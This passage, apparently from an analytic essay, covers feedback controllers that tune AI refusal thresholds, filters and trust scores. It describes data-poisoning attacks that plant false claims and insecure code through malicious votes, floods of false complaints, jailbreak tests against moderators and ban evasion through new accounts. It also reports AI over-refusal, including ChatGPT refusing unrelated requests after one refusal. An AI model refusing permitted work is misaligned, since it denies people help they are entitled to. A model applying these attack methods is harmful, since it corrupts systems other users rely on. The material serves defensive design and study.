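| Planted content | Chosen in multiple choice | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | Rose from 5% to 65% | Little or no effect |
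| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | Little or no effect |
| Code that skips a security check | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The code result is the most worrying, because people ask assistants to write code far more often than they ask them to choose between two statements. In the other two results, the votes changed which claim the model preferred when it saw both, but the model seldom produced the false one on its own. Planting false claims in open-ended answers took many more votes. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000, the model gave the planted answer 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to override its knowledge with a new claim.

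Adding ordinary votes weakened the attack surprisingly little. With 10,000 ordinary votes for every 100 malicious ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious votes all favour the same change, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and so don't counteract it. The threshold controller differs in an important way, because any undisputed decision there helps to undo a false complaint.

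These results don't show that one person could do the same to a commercial assistant. The researchers built the training sets themselves rather than submitting votes to a live service. They checked some results on a second small model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They also found that GPT-5 produced the unwanted content on request about 43% of the time, but they didn't train it. Commercial services may also filter votes or collect far more than 10,000.

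The training method also seems to matter. The main tests used a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. For another common method, which learns from pairs of answers, the paper gives figures of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. It describes these effects as comparable to those in the main tests, but they look much weaker.

### Certifying a bound on the damage

Tests like these measure only the attacks that researchers thought of, and a cleverer attacker might do more damage. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, instead calculate a limit on the damage that any attacker, including one who watches the model and adapts, could do within certain rules.

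They treat the attack as a control problem, with the attacker as a second controller acting on the same system. The state is the model's current parameters, x. At each step, the model learns from one report. With probability ε, the report comes from the attacker, who knows x and can choose any report within fixed limits, such as a maximum size. Otherwise, it comes from an honest user. The attacker tries to maximise the long-run average damage, so they may send a report that does little harm now if it allows a later one to do more.

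To bound the damage, the defender picks a function V of the parameters and finds a constant C for which this always holds:

damage(x) ≤ C + V(x) − expected V(x′)

Here x′ is the state after the next update, and the inequality must hold for every possible state and every report the attacker could submit. V works like a store of future damage, so an attacker can exceed C at one step only by reducing V. When the inequality is summed over many steps, each V(x′) cancels with the next step's V(x), leaving only the first and last values. Dividing by the number of steps makes those negligible, so long-run average damage can't exceed C. The same cancellation proved the guarantee for θ. A different V gives a different C, and Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions for a V that gives a small C.

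The learning rate is the gain in this loop, and lowering it reduces error only up to a point. Suppose a record keeps a running average of scores by moving a fraction η of the way towards each new score. Honest scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and 2% of scores come from an attacker who always submits 10. The typical error is about 0.44 with η at 0.1 and 0.23 with η at 0.01. No learning rate can bring it below 0.20, because the attacker's scores shift the average itself from 0 to 0.20. The lower rate also makes the record slower to follow a genuine change in honest users' scores. It needs 229 scores to move nine tenths of the way, compared with 22 at the higher rate.

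Bose and colleagues therefore choose the learning rate that minimises the model's ordinary error plus a multiple of its certified damage. They choose the strength of regularisation, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, in the same way. Regularisation limits how far repeated false reports can move the model, but too much of it also stops the model learning from honest reports.

They applied the method to training a reward model on HelpSteer, a public collection of answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A fixed language model turned each prompt and answer into 30 numbers, and the reward model computed a weighted sum of them. The reward model held up better against simulated attacks under settings with low certified damage, and badly chosen settings left it vulnerable.

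The experiment covers only this simple reward model, not a language model trained on its scores. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work. The certificate limits only the long-run average damage, so damage could briefly exceed that limit. It also holds only if the operator knows the attacker's share of reports, so an operator who assumes 2% when fake accounts supply 10% has no guarantee.

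Another of their results is hard to reconcile with their model. They report that adding random noise to each update protected a running average from attack. But an attacker who can see every update could work out the noise and act as if it weren't there. The noise would then only add error, so the certified damage should be lowest without it.

### Defences and real complaints from a minority

An operator can start by capping the number of reports that count from each user, or by giving each further report less weight, as Bursztein recommends. If the assistant's operator counts one complaint per verified user, raising θ by 0.2 takes 43 accounts. Requiring more evidence before a new rule takes effect, as LiSA does, also raises the number of accounts needed. But attackers can buy accounts, and Bursztein says such limits are a major reason for the black market in them.

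The cap also hides how often real problems occur. A nurse whom the assistant wrongly refuses 20 times a week counts no more than someone it refuses once. Verification may exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as those asking about illegal drugs or domestic violence. The operator could give trusted accounts more votes, though people can earn trust in order to abuse it later.

Medians and trimmed means discount extreme reports, whoever sends them. Suppose the operator calculates each user's rate of wrongful refusals, and the overall 5% again combines 1% for 90% of users with 41% for the other 10%. The median is 1%, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest tenth. A controller that uses either one will lower θ as if the assistant were too permissive, which gives the 10% even more refusals.

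Ignoring the 10% is the correct defence if they are lying, but if they are nurses, it silences the people with the strongest complaint. No formula that uses only the reports can distinguish these cases, because the reports could be identical in both.

Medians work better when people sincerely disagree about how a model should behave and might exaggerate to get their way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one strategic rater can almost completely spoil an existing training method. In the paper's example, the rater gains influence over the whole result by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

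Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with ten raters, any method that removes every incentive to lie can end up with a tenth of the best achievable average satisfaction. Their proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either always obey one rater or always choose between the same two options. They avoid the worst case by estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the median for each feature of an answer. The incentive to lie then shrinks as the raters supply more data, provided that the model can adjust each feature independently.

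Using the median of raters' reports can also mean repeatedly disregarding someone who is right. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) models raters who want the system to adopt their own report, so those with unusual views gain by reporting something closer to the middle. The system's total error can then grow in proportion to time, even if one rater is right on every question. Weighting raters by their past accuracy could reduce this error, but it would require a way to find out who had been right.

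Zhang and colleagues suggest anomaly checks for signs of coordination, such as reports that arrive at fixed intervals, a sudden surge from one region, and high ratings for unsafe answers. Reports at exact intervals are fairly good evidence that a script is sending them. A surge is much weaker evidence of coordination, because a faulty update that makes the assistant refuse nurses' requests would also cause a wave of similar complaints, perhaps from a few hospital networks.

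If attacks are rare, even an accurate check for them can discard mostly real complaints. Suppose a service has five attacks and 500 genuine surges of complaints in a year, and the check flags 90% of the attacks and 2% of the genuine surges. It would flag four or five attacks and ten genuine surges, so more than two thirds of the flagged surges would be genuine. It is therefore better to investigate flagged complaints than to delete them because of the flag alone.

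Independent audit is the strongest of these defences because the attacker can't choose what the auditors read. If auditors draw 200 requests at random from each day's million, someone who sends 1,000 requests a day will appear in the sample about once every five days. To raise the measured rate of wrongful refusals by one percentage point, they would need to send about 10,000 requests a day that the assistant refuses but honest auditors think it should have answered. They could do this with harmless requests that look dangerous, but it would be much harder than submitting false complaints.

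A random audit can still be a slow way to detect problems that affect a minority of users. If nurses send 0.5% of requests, the auditors will see about one of their requests a day. They would need 24 days to estimate a 41% rate of wrongful refusals with a standard error of ten percentage points, whereas nurses could complain within minutes. It therefore makes sense for the operator to use complaints to choose what to audit, and to base any changes on the audit's results. Bursztein similarly warns against a direct loop between feedback and penalties. If auditors confirm the nurses' complaints, the operator can change how the assistant handles questions about medicines without raising θ for everybody.

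Attackers can try to bury those complaints under false ones. Suppose 240 people have real complaints and auditors read a random 200, so each complaint has an 83% chance of review. If an attacker adds 2,160 false complaints, the chance falls to 8%. Picking accounts at random before picking complaints would help unless the attacker has thousands of accounts.

AI auditors could read every complaint but may miss problems that users notice. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), answers written with user feedback resolved more of the known problems, but an AI judge tended to prefer answers written without it. An operator who lets such a judge decide which complaints are genuine could reject correct ones.

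Retrained models need a different kind of audit because a planted claim may affect only a few answers. Bursztein recommends testing every new version on a curated set of examples and comparing it with the previous version on the same traffic. A general test isn't enough, since the model Hillel and colleagues attacked scored about the same on general knowledge afterwards. A more direct check would be to run each new version on the prompts that received the most votes, with any instructions from the voter removed.

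## Controllers that keep a record on each account

When all accounts share a threshold, false complaints change the answers everyone gets. If each account had its own threshold θ, the 43 false complaints that raised it from 0.70 to 0.90 would loosen the assistant only for the person who sent them. That would still be bad if the person wanted dangerous answers. Perhaps for that reason, the account-level systems that companies describe mostly tighten restrictions, and are less strict than the default only for people who have passed some check.

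An account record also holds far less data than a shared one. With a million pooled decisions, an operator can measure a 5% error rate to within about 0.04 percentage points, but one flag among an account's 20 requests is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. A single mistake in an account record can determine how the assistant treats one person for weeks, whereas in a shared record it would be diluted among everyone's results.

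### What the companies disclose

Anthropic describes its systems in *Our Approach to User Safety*, *Safeguards warnings and appeals* and, for its coding agent Claude Code, *Permission modes*. OpenAI's equivalent pages are *Cybersecurity checks*, *Safety checks* and *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

| System | Trigger | What changes | How it ends | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's enhanced filters | Repeated policy violations (number undisclosed) | Harm detection becomes more sensitive | After "a period of no or few violations" (length undisclosed) | Email about a warning, or a form for a ban; no appeal described for the filters |
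| OpenAI's cyber limits in its API | Suspicious activity above undisclosed thresholds | A customer or one end user temporarily loses access to the model | After seven days | Contact Support |
| OpenAI's biology and chemistry checks in its API | Repeated high-risk requests, or one high-confidence violation | Warnings and loss of access for a customer, or a block on an end user | No end date given for a customer; OpenAI can't currently unblock an end user | No appeal described |
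| ChatGPT's age prediction | Signals such as topics and times of use | Protections for teenagers | Proof of age, or a new prediction | Selfie or ID check |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total | A person has to approve actions | The person approves the action | Approve the action, or report a false positive |

Age prediction only loosely fits the definition of a controller, because it is based on how people use their accounts rather than on how ChatGPT's outputs turned out.

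People doing security work may also see a message saying that OpenAI has temporarily limited their access or sent a request to a fallback model. OpenAI's stated reasons include requests that look high-risk or are too ambiguous to answer safely. Users can contest the decision through Support.

Companies can also disclose less over time. In an earlier version of a help page, OpenAI explained that many risky-looking cybersecurity or biology requests could lead to extra checks on everything an account sent, on any subject. New activity could extend the checks, and negative feedback would not immediately lift them. The current version, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, describes neither the account-level trigger nor how long the checks last, so users can't tell from it whether OpenAI has dropped the rule or only stopped describing it.

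One account can also serve many people. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account. OpenAI may cut off an entire organisation over cyber risk if it doesn't send a separate identifier for each end user. If a homework app with 50,000 pupils sends no identifiers, a few pupils could make everyone lose access, much as attackers can with a shared record.

Claude Code has the most fully documented rule. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. The rule sets two limits, three blocks in a row and 20 in total, which detect different problems. If the classifier wrongly blocked one action in 100 at random, the total would reach 20 after about 2,000 actions, but three blocks in a row would take about a million. Three in a row therefore suggests a persistent disagreement, and Anthropic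 says the usual cause is that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If nobody is present to approve the action, it doesn't run and the agent continues working.

The person who takes over may be a worse judge than the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts rejected about 5%. However, the testers had no warning, and three blocks in a row might make a user more careful.

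A session can also act as if it kept a record, even when no rule for doing so is documented. DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, began 30 ChatGPT sessions by uploading a copyrighted photo and asking ChatGPT to remove its watermark, which it refused to do. ChatGPT then refused 116 of 120 requests for unrelated pictures, such as a coffee cup on a table. In ten sessions without the upload, it refused none of 40 such requests. The refusals didn't become rarer within the ten minutes observed, but starting a new chat ended them.

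This was a small study of one product. No control session included a photo without the watermark request, so the photo itself may have caused some refusals. ChatGPT might also have refused just because it rereads the conversation, which wouldn't make it a controller.

### How long a bad mark lasts

None of these pages gives a formula for trust, but a running average shows the choices an operator faces:

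T(t+1) = λT(t) + (1 − λ)x(t)

Here T is the account's trust score, and x(t) is 1 if interaction t was acceptable and 0 if the operator flagged it. The constant λ is the share of the old score kept after each interaction, so a higher λ makes past interactions affect the score for longer.

| | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from a perfect score after one flag | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Acceptable interactions needed to undo half that fall | 7 | 69 |
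| Acceptable interactions needed to return to 0.95 if the score was exactly 0.95 before the flag | 11 | 18 |
| Acceptable interactions needed to return to 0.99 if the score was exactly 0.99 before the flag | 23 | 69 |

If the operator applies stronger filters whenever T is below 0.95, slower forgetting (a higher λ) makes a single mistaken flag less likely to trigger them. With λ at 0.9, one mistaken flag triggers the filters for seven interactions. With λ at 0.99, the same flag lowers a perfect score only to 0.99, and it takes six flags in a row to trigger the filters. If the operator also raises the threshold to 0.995, one flag is again enough, and the filters stay on for 69 interactions, which is about a week for someone who uses the assistant ten times a day but seven months for someone who uses it ten times a month.

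The operator could let flags fade with time instead. Everyone would then wait equally long, but a repeat offender could recover by doing nothing.

Any value of λ that shortens the wait for the stronger filters to be lifted for people flagged by mistake also shortens it for repeat offenders, because the score does not distinguish mistaken flags from correct ones. With λ at 0.9 and the threshold at 0.95, an offender who sends 11 acceptable requests after each misuse can always begin the next one without the stronger filters. With λ at 0.99 and the threshold at 0.995, the offender needs to send 109.

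A restriction can also prolong itself. Suppose λ is 0.99, and the ordinary filter wrongly flags 2% of a nurse's requests while the enhanced filter wrongly flags 8%. The nurse's score averages 0.98 under the ordinary filter and 0.92 under the enhanced one. If an unlucky run of flags takes the score below 0.95, the enhanced filter comes on and tends to keep it below 0.95, even though the nurse's requests haven't changed. The operator can avoid this by using the enhanced filter to block requests but counting only the violations that the ordinary filter would have flagged. Anthropic doesn't say which filter's flags count towards ending its restrictions.

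Timers that restart have a similar effect. If a restriction ends only after seven days without a flag, someone whose legitimate work draws a flag on 10% of days will wait 11 days on average. If it draws a flag on 30% of days, the average wait is 37 days.

### Spending trust and changing names

A user can build up a good score in order to misuse the assistant later. With λ at 0.99 and the threshold at 0.95, someone with a perfect score can misuse the assistant five times in a row before the stronger filters start. About 390 harmless requests then raise the score enough to do it again, and a script can send those with little effort. Giving flags extra weight makes the attack harder, but it also makes the effects of mistaken flags last longer. For the most dangerous requests, it seems safer not to relax the filters at all for good behaviour.

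Even a short record can give people who want to keep using a service a reason to behave well. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) studies sellers whose customers see only a summary of the seller's last few actions. In a natural class of games, a patient seller can still earn high returns from a good reputation, however short the customers' memory. The incentive is much weaker for someone who plans to leave. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) assumes that people don't know in advance when they will leave, because otherwise they might cheat just before going.

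Friedman and Resnick mainly study people who discard a bad record by taking a new name. In their model, random pairs of players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the history attached to each name, and players can change names without penalty. If players treat newcomers well, anyone can cheat, change names and start again.

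One solution is for everyone to stop cooperating after any act of cheating, but then a single mistake or malicious person ends cooperation for the whole community. A more robust solution is to make newcomers cooperate while established members sometimes cheat them, which gives people a reason to keep an established name. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can do substantially better.

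The proof has two main steps. First, established members must expect to do sufficiently better than newcomers, or they would cheat and return under a new name. Second, the least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer benefits from newcomers to established members. If a share α of people leaves each period, the community loses α/(2 − α) of the value of full cooperation to these dues, or about 5% when a tenth leave.

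For the assistant, a new account must not start with a better score than a restricted account has. If new accounts start at 0 and the stronger filters apply below 0.95, honest newcomers need 29 acceptable interactions to reach that threshold when λ is 0.9, and 299 when λ is 0.99. This burden is also wasteful, because strict filtering of newcomers benefits people with established accounts only if it prevents misuse.

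Banned users can return by opening another account. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 after investigating signs of possible violent intentions. In February 2026, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the user's second account only after police named the attacker. OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who return, and has promised to improve it.

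Friedman and Resnick consider charging for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor newcomers. They prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks that the person hasn't already had one, then uses a cryptographic method to certify the pseudonym without seeing it. People then can't shed a bad reputation by changing pseudonyms, and their real names stay private. This also makes a mistaken flag harder to escape, because an honest user whose appeal fails can currently open a new account as a last resort.

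### When repeated flags are good evidence

Operators have good reason to treat repeat misuse differently if flags are independent. Suppose one account in 1,000 is malicious, and the operator flags 20% of requests from malicious accounts and 0.5% of requests from the rest. The chance that an account is malicious is then about 4% after one flagged request and over 98% after three in a row.

Suppose that ten of those 1,000 accounts belong to nurses and security researchers, whose honest requests the operator also flags 20% of the time. After three flags in a row, an account has only a 9% chance of being malicious, because professionals with the same record outnumber malicious users by ten to one. The professionals' flags aren't independent, since the same kind of question causes the same mistake each time.

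Small differences in error rates can therefore lead to large differences in how users are treated. With λ at 0.99 and the threshold at 0.95, an honest user who is wrongly flagged on 1% of requests spends less than 0.01% of the time under the stronger filters, while one who is wrongly flagged on 5% spends nearly half the time under them.

Restricting accounts by their number of flags, rather than the share of their requests that are flagged, penalises heavy use. If the operator restricts any account with three flags in a month and wrongly flags 0.5% of requests, someone who sends 300 requests that month has a 19% chance of being restricted, compared with about one in 2,000 for someone who sends 30. Using a rate avoids this but is unreliable for light users, since one flag in five requests is already 20%.

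### Credentials as well as history

Credentials can separate professionals from malicious users when their histories look alike. An early version of this idea came from Hu, Dong and Huang (2024), in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They combined credentials from outside bodies with a score for each user's history:

history score = (a + c + 1) / (a + n · b + 2)

Here a and b count safe and unsafe messages, with older messages counting less, and n gives unsafe messages extra weight. The term c is a bonus for messages that resemble the user's earlier ones, which could disadvantage people who ask about many subjects. Without the bonus or the reduced weight for older messages, 50 safe messages give a score of 0.98. After one unsafe message, returning to that score takes 51 more safe messages if n is 1, and 510 if n is 10.

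In tests with harmful prompts, the system allowed 97.5% of verified experts' prompts in their own field and 0.8% of those outside it. Llama Guard, a filter without trust scores, allowed 96.3% of prompts in the expert's field and 89.9% of those outside it. But the users were synthetic, and the researchers had configured every system to recognise them as experts. The results therefore support the claim that the system can match topics to professions more than the claim that a user's history predicts misuse.

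Hu and colleagues also argue that their system resists people who mix harmless and malicious requests. Their formula gives all the weight to the credential if a top-ranked body issued it, and all the weight to history if the history score is too low. It doesn't specify which rule applies when both conditions hold, which is the case where this resistance matters most. The system does require users to verify their credentials again after every ten high-risk interactions.

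OpenAI runs a credential-based programme for security work, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, and now calls the access it grants Daybreak. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. The programme should reduce wrongful refusals for those who qualify, but it excludes people who can't afford to join or have reasons to stay anonymous. OpenAI also removed some approved users' access after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

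### Proportion, privacy and appeals

The more harm a wrong restriction would do, the more evidence an operator should need before imposing it. Weak evidence can justify a delay of a few seconds, which OpenAI uses as an early response to possible biology or chemistry misuse in its API. A block that OpenAI can't reverse is much harder to justify, because even a highly confident classifier is sometimes wrong. For cyber risk, OpenAI requires human review and warnings before it cuts off an individual end user, which is a better safeguard than relying on a classifier's confidence.

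Age prediction has milder consequences, because adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers keep their accounts. However, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company applies the teenage protections when it isn't confident of someone's age, so more of the mistakes affect adults. Neither of OpenAI's pages gives an error rate. If 10% of users were under 18, and the system identified 90% of them while misclassifying 5% of adults, a third of the accounts it restricted would belong to adults.

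The system also reduces people's privacy. It uses the topics they discuss and the times they are active, and adults can end the predictions only by giving a selfie or ID to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only age information. This limits the exposure, but people still have to reveal more about themselves to correct the system's mistake.

Appeals are the main way to correct an account record, but they are a poor guide to how many records are wrong. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post, gives Anthropic's figures for July to December 2025 as 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The number of mistaken bans would be 1,700 if every other ban was right, but about 47,000 if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. Some of these bans also had nothing to do with the model's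 behaviour, since Anthropic bans accounts created in unsupported locations.

A successful appeal should remove the flag from the record as well as lift the restriction. If the operator leaves the flag in the score, the account stays closer to the threshold, and the next mistaken flag is more likely to restrict it again.

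## Limits on how far and how fast a controller may move

In the earlier example, 43 false complaints raised θ from 0.70 to 0.90 within minutes because no rule limited how far or how fast it could move. An operator can add such limits without knowing which complaints are false. But most limits also slow the correction of real errors, so the operator has to decide which mistakes to risk.

### Hard bounds and windup

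A hard bound is a value that the setting may not pass. Suppose θ normally sits at 0.72, where wrongful refusals are 5%, and the operator caps it at 0.80. This cap removes the guarantee on the long-run average, because θ can no longer rise to the point where the assistant refuses nothing.

A bound can also cause trouble after the problem has gone. Suppose new traffic adds eight percentage points to wrongful refusals. With k at 0.5, raising θ to its cap removes four of them, which leaves the rate at 9%. If the program keeps a running sum of its corrections and caps only the value it sends to the assistant, the sum keeps growing, by 0.02 a day with γ at 0.5 and same-day audits. After 20 daily updates at the cap, the sum is 1.20 and θ is still 0.80.

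The traffic then returns to normal. Wrongful refusals fall to 1%, so the assistant is now too permissive, but the sum has to shrink from 1.20 to 0.80 before θ can move. This is windup. The usual remedy is to halt the sum at the cap while still accepting corrections that lower it:

| Days after traffic returns to normal | θ with windup | Wrongful refusals | θ with the sum halted | Wrongful refusals |
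|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.0% | 0.80 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.0% | 0.74 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.0% | 0.72 | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.0% | 0.72 | 5.0% |
| 25 | 0.74 | 4.1% | 0.72 | 5.0% |
| 30 | 0.72 | 4.8% | 0.72 | 5.0% |

Windup makes the assistant too permissive for 20 extra days, during which it answers requests it would normally refuse, including harmful ones. It also keeps the average refusal rate on target, since 20 days at 9% and 20 days at 1% average 5%. With the sum halted, the average over the same 40 days is 6.6%. Halting the sum therefore means not making up for the excess errors, which seems right here because people whom the assistant wrongly refused last month gain little if it is too permissive this month.

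Åström and Murray (2020) simulate the same problem in *Feedback Systems* with a car whose cruise control meets a steep hill. The throttle opens fully, but the car still slows down and the error keeps accumulating. The car regains its set speed after 20 seconds, but the accumulated error holds the throttle open, so the car overshoots and takes another 15 seconds to settle. Their remedy feeds the difference between the requested and actual throttle back into the accumulated error, which keeps the request close to the limit and removes the overshoot.

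They also note that saturation breaks the feedback loop, because the setting no longer responds to the measurement. On a chart, a θ stuck at 0.80 looks much like a θ that has settled there, so the program should alert someone when θ reaches a bound.

The size of errors in the opposite direction limits how fast the sum can unwind. Wrongful refusals can't fall more than five percentage points below a 5% target, so the sum can shrink by at most 0.025 a day. With the same gain, the sum for harmful answers, which have a 1% target, can shrink by at most 0.005 a day. If harmful answers stayed at 5% for 20 days while θ sat at its strictest bound, windup would keep θ there for at least another 80 days.

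### Maximum steps

A maximum step limits how far θ can move in a given time. If the operator allows a net change of 0.01 a day, an attacker needs 20 days of false complaints to raise θ from 0.70 to 0.90, instead of a few minutes, so auditors have time to notice. The limit has to apply per day, because a limit of 0.01 per update would do almost nothing in an assistant that updates θ after each of a million daily decisions.

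A maximum step barely affects small corrections but slows large ones. If wrongful refusals start at 9%, they fall to 5.4% after ten days with the limit and 5.2% without it. If they start at 25%, removing nine tenths of the error takes 36 days with the limit and about eight without it. The program has to add each correction to the θ it actually applied. Otherwise the sum of corrections moves further than the applied θ, which causes windup even without a hard bound.

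Lowering the gain would instead slow every correction, large or small. Both methods loosen the guarantee on the average, but a daily limit can loosen it much more on a busy service. Under the daily limit, θ would need 28 days to rise from 0.72 to 1.00, and the number of wrongful refusals in that time would depend on the traffic.

### Ignoring small errors

Gui and colleagues note that a controller with a constant step moves the threshold after every observation, even when the data are stable. Engineers often add a dead band, a range around the target in which the controller does nothing.

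With 200 audited requests a day, a dead band of ±3 percentage points would leave θ unchanged on about 29 days in 30 if the true rate were 5%. But if the true rate rose to 7% and stayed there, the controller would still leave θ unchanged on about three days in four. Xu's integral gate, described earlier, handles this better because it sums small errors until they justify a change.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses limits of this kind to decide when to retrain a model that detects toxic comments. The system compares new comments with a reference set on several measures and retrains the model if any measure passes its limit. On a set of later comments from the same source, the overall change in language was 0.08, far below its limit of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking people's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic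 and missed by the model had risen by 1.2 points. Both increases exceeded their limit of half a point, and an operator who watched only the overall measure would have missed them.

In a harder test on a different dataset, the model caught 85% of toxic comments after retraining, up from 71%. By the paper's figures, the harmless comments it flagged also rose, from about 28% to 32% of all comments. The tests used existing datasets with known labels, and both involved a shift, so they don't show how often the limits would trigger needlessly. Xin and colleagues describe the limits as operational choices.

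### Minimum evidence in LiSA

At the end of each day, LiSA, the fixed guardrail with a memory built from user reports, adds at most three broad rules. As explained earlier, a broad rule takes effect only when its score, a cautious estimate of its accuracy, reaches a cut-off. Kim and colleagues used the 5% quantile of the Beta distribution as the score and set the cut-off at 0.55. If a rule has s supporting reports and no contradictions, the score is:

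0.05^(1/(s+1))

Four supporting reports without a contradiction give 0.549, just below the 0.55 threshold, and five give 0.607, so the rule can take effect at the fifth. One contradiction raises the requirement to about seven supporting reports, and five contradictions raise it to about 15. Under the calculation's assumptions, a rule that passes has at least a 95% chance of being right more than 55% of the time. That is a low standard for a safety rule, although five supporting reports without a contradiction imply an expected accuracy of about 86%.

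Broad rules can also cover cases that need opposite verdicts. For example, colleagues may share details about routine coordination but shouldn't share a client's insurance information with someone who has no need to know it. When similar cases in the reports have different correct verdicts, LiSA writes narrower local rules for each verdict. The guardrail receives these rules with their counts of supporting and contradicting cases. The rules don't have to meet the 0.55 cut-off, because Kim and colleagues worried that it would suppress the exceptions they describe. One report of each kind is enough to create these rules, so a single false report could introduce a misleading exception.

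Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two sets of privacy decisions, PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+, and on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. The scores below are averages across the three sets of macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for both verdicts and has a maximum of 1:

| Version | Correct reports | 20% of reported labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrail with no memory | 0.818 | 0.818 |
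| LiSA without the evidence requirement | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

The evidence requirement therefore did not lower the score when the reports were correct, and it preserved much of the gain when they were wrong. A version that required 55% accuracy regardless of the number of reports would accept a rule after one supporting report. A version that judged rules by their observed accuracy scored 0.883 with flipped labels, between the scores of the other two versions. With correct reports, the local rules mattered more, since removing them lowered the score to 0.931.

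In the simulated deployment, the guardrail handled 50 or 60 requests a day for five to ten days, and LiSA received a report of every mistake each evening. Real users would miss many mistakes, especially harmful actions that the guardrail allowed. The flipped labels were also random and independent, whereas an organised group would push them all in the same direction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong. They also didn't validate separate cut-offs for rules that allow and rules that refuse.

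LiSA's method of counting support weakens the requirement further. When LiSA creates a rule, it counts every report from that day with the same verdict as support, regardless of topic. Suppose users report eight mistakes in a day, seven of them wrongful refusals. A new rule that allows people to share public information starts with seven supports and one contradiction, enough to take effect the next day, even if only two of the reports concerned public information. LiSA also counts reports rather than people, so an operator would still need the caps on each user's influence discussed earlier.

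### Small steps in a self-tuning moderator

Zhang (2025), in *A Real-Time, Self-Tuning Moderator Framework for Adversarial Prompt Detection*, takes the opposite approach and adjusts after every review, but only slightly. The moderator has 30 descriptions of prompts, ten each classed as supportive, neutral and adversarial. A language model picks the five that best fit a new prompt, and the program adds the weights of any supportive ones among them and subtracts those of any adversarial ones. Another instance of the same model then reviews either the prompt or the answer and may raise or lower weights by 0.01.

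All weights start at 1.00, so a prompt with three adversarial and two supportive descriptions has a total of −1. Changing the sign of that total through one weight would take about 100 adjustments. But a prompt with two of each has a total of zero, and a single adjustment can make it positive or negative. A small change to a setting can therefore have a large effect when many cases are on the boundary.

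The limit also has a gap, because the reviewer can add new adversarial descriptions, each with a base score of −1. Nothing in the automatic process adds supportive descriptions or removes adversarial ones, so automatic changes can only make the list stricter.

In a test of 65 prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, 63.1% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, 16.6% got past the moderator alone, and 3.1% got past both. Using both also led to more refusals on 800 benign and controversial prompts. Gemini refused 12.3% of these, the moderator refused 18.5%, and at least one of the two refused 24.8%. Based on Zhang's counts, adding the moderator to Gemini raised refusals from 7% to 15% on the benign prompts and from 24% to 46% on the controversial ones.

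Most of this effect came from having a moderator at all, as a separate test on 200 attacks and 200 benign prompts shows:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 70.0% | 6.0% |
| Moderator with its original weights | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Same, with live tuning | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| Moderator with weights from the earlier tests | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Same, with live tuning | 10.5% | 12.0% |

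Live tuning stopped six more attacks with the original weights and two more with the adjusted ones, but differences this small could be due to chance. The effect may be small partly because the total of the weights only decides which kind of review a prompt gets, and the reviewer makes the final decision. The results are good evidence for a second check on each prompt, but weak evidence for tuning that check after every prompt.

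### Tests before release

A change to a model's weights has no natural maximum size, since a small numerical change can affect many answers. An operator can instead test each candidate model before release, as Cursor does with Composer. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise rule for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which department should handle a customer's message.

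When labelled examples of a new task arrive, their system trains an updated model and compares it with the current one on 80 examples kept out of training. It counts only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the update made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either model. The system accepts the update only if a lead as large as the new model's would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, and if accuracy on older tasks falls by no more than five percentage points. Otherwise, it restores the current model.

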